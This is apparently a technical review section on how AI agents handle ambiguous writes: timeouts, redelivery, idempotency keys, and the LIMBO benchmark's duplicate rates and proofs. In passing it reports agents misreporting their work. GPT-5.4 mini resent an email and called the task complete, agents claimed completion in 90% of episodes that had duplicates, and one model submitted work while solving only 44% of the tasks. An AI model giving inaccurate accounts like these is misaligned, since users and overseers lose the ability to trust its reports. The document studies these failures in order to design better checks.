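Those 393 runs are a strong argument for better models. A harness can confirm that the service stored what the agent sent, but it often can't check whether the agent should have sent it. A better model can infer that from the user's request and choose which effects to check. It can also handle situations that nobody wrote a postcondition for, whereas the learned rules in Outcome Monitors missed more than half of the unfamiliar faults.

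Models may also get better at using evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol answered wrongly only 2.3% of the time when it was given a warning and allowed not to answer. ANTE shows that training can improve a model's forecasts, and the improvement extended to other kinds of tasks, including an average gain of 6.2 points across 11 reasoning benchmarks. Enforcement often replaces a wrong answer with no answer, which doesn't complete the user's task.

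One argument for enforcement is that even the best model needs an extra query when a reply is uninformative, and a harness can make that query every time. With enforcement, results also varied much less between models. A warning plus permission left 0% to 59% of answers wrong, depending on the open model, while SilentGuard left at most 4%. Developers often switch models, and a check in the harness will still run after the switch.

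*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works plus practitioner reports, argues more broadly for outside checks. It concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. Jarmak's design lets an agent's own report mark an attempt as ready for checking, but requires independently observed evidence to mark the work as complete. In one example from the review, a model submitted work in every trial but had solved only 44% of the tasks according to an outside test.

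The case for enforcing a check, rather than just notifying the model, is stronger when someone can write an exact postcondition, such as "invoice 204 exists and its amount is 1,250". Letting the model decide whether to respect such a check has little benefit, and the experiments suggest that it often won't. A looser check may itself be wrong, so a notice with useful next steps is safer. An enforced read-back is easier to justify for a payment or a deletion than for a draft, which the agent can fix later.

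## What should an agent do when a write times out or may have run twice?

The safest response to a timeout is to repeat the request with the same idempotency key as the first attempt. An idempotency key is a label that lets the service recognize a repeat and carry out the write at most once. If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent should check whether the write took effect before trying again. But a check can't detect a request still on its way, so for an important write the agent may have to wait or ask a person.

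### Three outcomes behind one timeout

Suppose an agent tells a payment service to charge a customer €40, and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds. Here is how each of the three possible outcomes would unfold:

```
                     Never executed    Reply lost        Still in progress

 0 s  agent sends    request vanishes  request arrives   request joins a queue
 2 s                                   charge, €40
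 3 s                                   reply vanishes
30 s  agent gets     timeout           timeout           timeout
31 s  lookup shows   no charge         charge, €40       no charge
90 s                                                     charge, €40

Charges at the end,
if the agent repeats
the request at 32 s  1                 2                 2
```

The lookup at 31 seconds identifies the lost reply. It returns the same result in the other two cases, so the agent can't tell from it which one requires repeating the request.

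A failure to connect is less ambiguous than a timeout. Leach points out in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* that a client that never connected can safely try again. A harness should therefore report "could not connect" and "timed out" as separate errors, not both as a failed call.

A request may keep running after the client gives up on it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to treat a closed connection as a cancellation, but only recommends that it stop the work. After a broken connection, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. The server can't use that ID to recognize the repeat, so a write may run twice unless the tool has its own protection against duplicates.

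A write can also run twice without any error, which is called redelivery. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016) distinguishes retries that a user starts from automatic retries by client software or intermediaries, and from replays of the same data on the network. An agent may not know about the automatic retries or the replays. If the service carries out both copies, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

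### The LIMBO experiment

Li built the benchmark LIMBO (September 2026) to measure how agents handle these cases. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks are ordinary office work, such as billing several customers or announcing a release, and each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once.

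The simulator can attach any of 12 faults to a chosen write, and the fault and its timing are the same for every model. A ledger records each effect that actually occurs, and a program uses it to grade the run. A duplicate counts even if the agent later undoes it, because a refunded customer was still charged twice.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most used a minimal harness, and some used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate in the minimal harness:

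| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| It ran twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, isn't in the table because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes. It did worse than the others on every kind of fault.

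Frontier models handled lost replies well because they nearly always checked whether a write had run before repeating it. Agents also retried when necessary, completing 99% of the tasks in which the write had never run. A server error caused more duplicates than a timeout, probably because it looks more like a definite failure. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini got a server error after sending an email, sent the email again without checking, and reported the task as completed.

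The redelivery rate was 74% or 75% for all eight models in the table, as one would expect if it depends almost entirely on the service, since the agent had no error to react to.

Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the explained variation in duplicates. One factor was the tool's contract, which covers whether a write accepts a key or is safe to repeat, and what lookups the service offers. When an immediate lookup could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of that variation and the contract for 30%. When it couldn't, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. This split wasn't part of the original analysis plan, but it fits the pattern in the table.

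Telling agents to act exactly once made them more careful. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% after faults that a lookup could resolve, mostly because of weaker models, and from 58% to 71% when the original request was still in progress. Real instructions rarely include such a sentence, so the main results may understate how often agents duplicate actions in practice.

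Agents reported completion in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. They were also no more careful with writes they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A post that appeared twice

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. Its first request timed out but was still in progress:

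```

Posts on LinkedIn
 0 s   The agent publishes the announcement       0
       The tool returns a timeout                 0
       The agent lists recent posts               0
       The agent publishes again and gets "ok"    1
90 s   The first request finally runs             2
```

The agent did what a careful engineer would usually do, but the release still had two announcements. On the same task with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the on-call operator instead of publishing again, and the post appeared once.

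Waiting before the check didn't help the agents that tried it. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them used lookups that lag behind the true state, a problem known as delayed visibility.

An agent that waits out the documented lag before checking for an email can still send it twice, because the original request may run after the timeout. In LIMBO, a sent message can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. Suppose the request times out at 30 seconds but runs at 90 seconds. The message may not appear until 210 seconds. If the agent waits two minutes after the timeout, it checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

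### Why checking can't guarantee a single execution

Li proves that this problem doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. The proof concerns a write that has no key and has a new effect each time it runs. It compares two situations after a timeout at t₀, one in which the request never runs and one in which it runs after a further delay δ. Lookups lag behind the true state by up to λ.

1. Suppose the agent follows a policy that always completes the task in the first situation within time T.
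2. The request never ran, so the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. It must do so by t₀ + T.
3. In the second situation, the original has no visible effect until t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every lookup gives the same result in both situations.
4. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has therefore seen exactly the same things in both situations when it decides to send the request again. It makes the same decision in both.
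5. In the second situation, the original request then runs as well, so the write happens twice.

For example, if a policy always finishes within 10 minutes and lookups lag by two minutes, it will duplicate any request that runs more than 12 minutes after the timeout. A policy that waits longer will still duplicate requests that run late enough.

Several workarounds are possible, but each drops one of the proof's assumptions. An agent that never repeats the write avoids duplicates, but it leaves the task undone if the request was lost. A person may be able to see requests that the agent can't. Finally, if the service guarantees that no request runs later than a known limit Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, check once and act on the result. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

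### How an idempotency key works

With an idempotency key, an agent can retry a write without knowing whether the first attempt went through. The key is a random label that the client generates, sends with the write and reuses for any retry. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) sets out how a service should respond. It is still a draft internet standard, but payment companies such as Stripe, Adyen and PayPal already use keys in some form.

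| What the service receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carry out the write |
| A known key, after the first request has finished | Reply as for a completed write |
| A known key, while the first request is still running | Return a 409 "conflict" error |
| A known key with different content | Return a 422 error |

The 409 error shows that the original request is still in progress, so the agent should wait and try again with the same key. If the harness reduces the error to "request failed", the agent may start over with a new key and cause the duplicate that the service had just prevented.

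Li's second proof shows that keys are enough to make a write happen exactly once if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The shared key prevents the write from happening more than once, and the acknowledgement confirms that it happened.

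This also covers redelivery, but only if the first attempt had a key. A key added after something goes wrong won't stop a retry from repeating the first request's write.

Real services don't fully meet these conditions. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a deleted key runs as a new request. An agent that gets a timeout on Friday, waits for approval and retries with the same key on Monday could charge the customer twice.

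The same version saves the first reply, even if it is a server error, and returns it for every repeat of the request. This prevents a double charge, but the agent could keep retrying without learning whether the first charge went through. It has to look up the charge to find out. Version 2 instead tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated reply.

A service may also ignore the key. LIMBO's publishing tool accepts one for every social network, but only Mastodon uses it. The tool's description explains this, but an agent that overlooked it could retry in the false belief that the key would prevent a duplicate post.

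Some writes don't need keys. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice still leaves it closed, although the second request could undo a change someone made in between. But adding a comment or sending an email has a new effect each time.

Model Context Protocol's optional *Tasks* extension handles slow operations differently. The server chooses a task ID and returns it immediately, and the client uses it to check whether the work is still running, has finished or has failed. But if that first reply is lost, the client can't check the task because it has no ID, and the extension has no method for listing tasks. A client still has its idempotency key after a lost reply, because it chose the key before sending the request.

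### What happened when every write accepted a key

At first, only two of LIMBO's 11 non-idempotent write paths accepted a key: billing and publishing on Mastodon. Li then added keys to all of them and described the new parameter in each tool's documentation. Nothing else changed. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%:

| What happened to the write | Original services | Keys on every write |
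|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| It ran 90 seconds late | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| It ran twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the remaining duplicates came from misusing keys. In the late cases, agents that reused the original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts. In 56 attempts, the first request had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. Two agents created a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

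The harness can prevent these mistakes by attaching the key itself. With Li's wrapper, which attached the key and also checked before retrying, agents completed 99% of the tasks with every action happening exactly once.

The key has to identify the intended action. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's ID, the type of action, the content and a rounded timestamp. A retry that crosses into the next time period would get a new key, and two identical payments that the user wanted could share a key if they fell in the same period. The agent can avoid both problems by generating a random key when it first decides to act and storing it with that action.

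Duplicate rates varied little between harnesses. On the original services, they were 26% in the minimal harness and 27% to 30% in the three production ones. With keys on every write, GPT-5.6 Sol caused no duplicates in any of the four harnesses.

Automatic retries made the results much worse. Many software libraries repeat a failed request without telling the caller. When Li's harness did this up to three times without idempotency keys, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model saw anything. A library can avoid this by sending an idempotency key each time it retries, as the Stripe library that Leach describes does.

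### Waiting instead of using keys

Li also tested a harness that waited before checking. It blocked a repeated write until a set time after the first request, allowed for any documented lag in the lookup, and let the repeat through only if the lookup found nothing. Late requests always ran after 90 seconds in half of the test, while the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours in the other half.

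| Remedy | Done exactly once, 90-second delay | Done exactly once, varying delay | Average time per task, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | 71% | 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |
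| Keys that the harness attaches | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait did better than keys. It worked because it was longer than the delay, but the developers of a real harness would know how long to wait only if the service published a limit. When delays varied, even an hour wasn't enough, since 18% of the requests ran later than that.

The exact figures depend on the delays Li chose, and waiting would look better with a service that rarely runs anything more than a few minutes late. But waiting can't help with redelivery, because a success message doesn't prompt a retry.

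### How a lookup can do more harm than good

One might expect agents to cause the most duplicates when they have no way of checking a write. Among frontier models in LIMBO, the opposite happened. These rates cover faults in which the write, or part of it, took effect:

| Lookup available | Duplicates | Usual response to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 28% | The agent checked (96%) |
| Delayed | 31% | The agent checked (89%) |
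| None | 13% | The agent asked the operator (87%) |

When agents had a lookup, they relied on it, even though it couldn't show a request still in progress or a recent change. An empty result looked to them like proof that the write had failed. Without a lookup, agents knew they were uncertain and usually asked the simulated operator, who could see what had happened.

Immediate and delayed lookups give similar results in the table because neither can find a write that is still in progress. The delay matters more when the write went through and only the reply was lost. Among agents that checked before repeating such a write, 0.8% caused a duplicate with an immediate lookup and 13.4% with a delayed one.

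This isn't enough reason for developers to remove lookups, because the 13% comes from a single social network, and the operator always gave the right answer after 15 simulated minutes. A real person might take hours, or look at the same outdated list as the agent. It would be better to tell the agent what a lookup can miss. When Li removed the statements about delays from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was "not idempotent" had no clear effect.

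A harness can create the same false confidence. Li's wrapper included a message to the model that any repeated write would be verified before it was sent, but the wrapper's check, like the model's own, couldn't detect requests still in progress. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of the late cases, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in these cases rose from 50% to 71%.

### Testing a check before every retry

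Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper of this kind on one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper checks the postcondition and retries only if the check shows that the write is missing. It sends an idempotency key with each attempt.

The two simulated tasks were to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and to record an invoice. Timeouts, delayed lookups, partial writes and conflicts occurred at random, at three levels of frequency. At the high level, for instance, the probability of a timeout was 35%. Each figure is the share of 25 runs with a duplicate:

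| Fault level | Customer, no check | Customer, wrapper | Invoice, no check | Invoice, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high level, the wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, both versions succeeded at least 96% of the time, so checking only the final record would have missed most of the problem.

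The drop in duplicates at the high level is too large to attribute to chance, but the evidence is weaker elsewhere. Although Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in every setting, their p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low level and 0.0622 at the medium level, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The comparison is a bigger problem, because the prompt for the agent without the wrapper told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. The experiment therefore shows that checking is better than deliberately not checking. Li tested a similar wrapper on agents that were free to check for themselves, and it barely helped. Claude Opus 5.5 did 77% of tasks exactly once with or without it, and the weakest of the four models went from 59% to 62%.

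To find out which part of the wrapper mattered, Mansoor and colleagues ran a separate test on the customer task at the medium fault level:

| Version | Task success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did about as well as checking and retrying. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from checking, and that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. This is reasonable for the paper's simulator, where timeouts come after the service has received the request, so the write has often happened already. If requests were often lost before reaching the service, an agent that never retried would leave much more work undone.

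### When nothing settles the outcome

Sometimes a service has no keys and no time limit, a lookup finds nothing, and nobody is available to ask. The agent then has to choose between a possible duplicate and a possible omission. Let q be the probability that the original request is still on its way, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of a missing write. Repeating the write has an expected cost of q·D, and leaving it has an expected cost of (1 − q)·M. Repeating is better only if

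q < M / (M + D).

If a duplicate chat message is as bad as a missing one, the agent should repeat the message whenever the original has probably failed. If a duplicate payment is 20 times as bad as a missing one, the agent should repeat the payment only when q, the probability that the original went through, is below 1/21, or about 5%. An agent can rarely estimate q that precisely after a timeout, so it should normally not repeat the payment.

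The agent can continue with steps that don't depend on the uncertain write and check again at the end, when a delayed request is more likely to have run. In its final report, it should name the write, say when it sent the request and what the last lookup showed, and describe the outcome as unconfirmed. The user can then check for a duplicate or missing charge.
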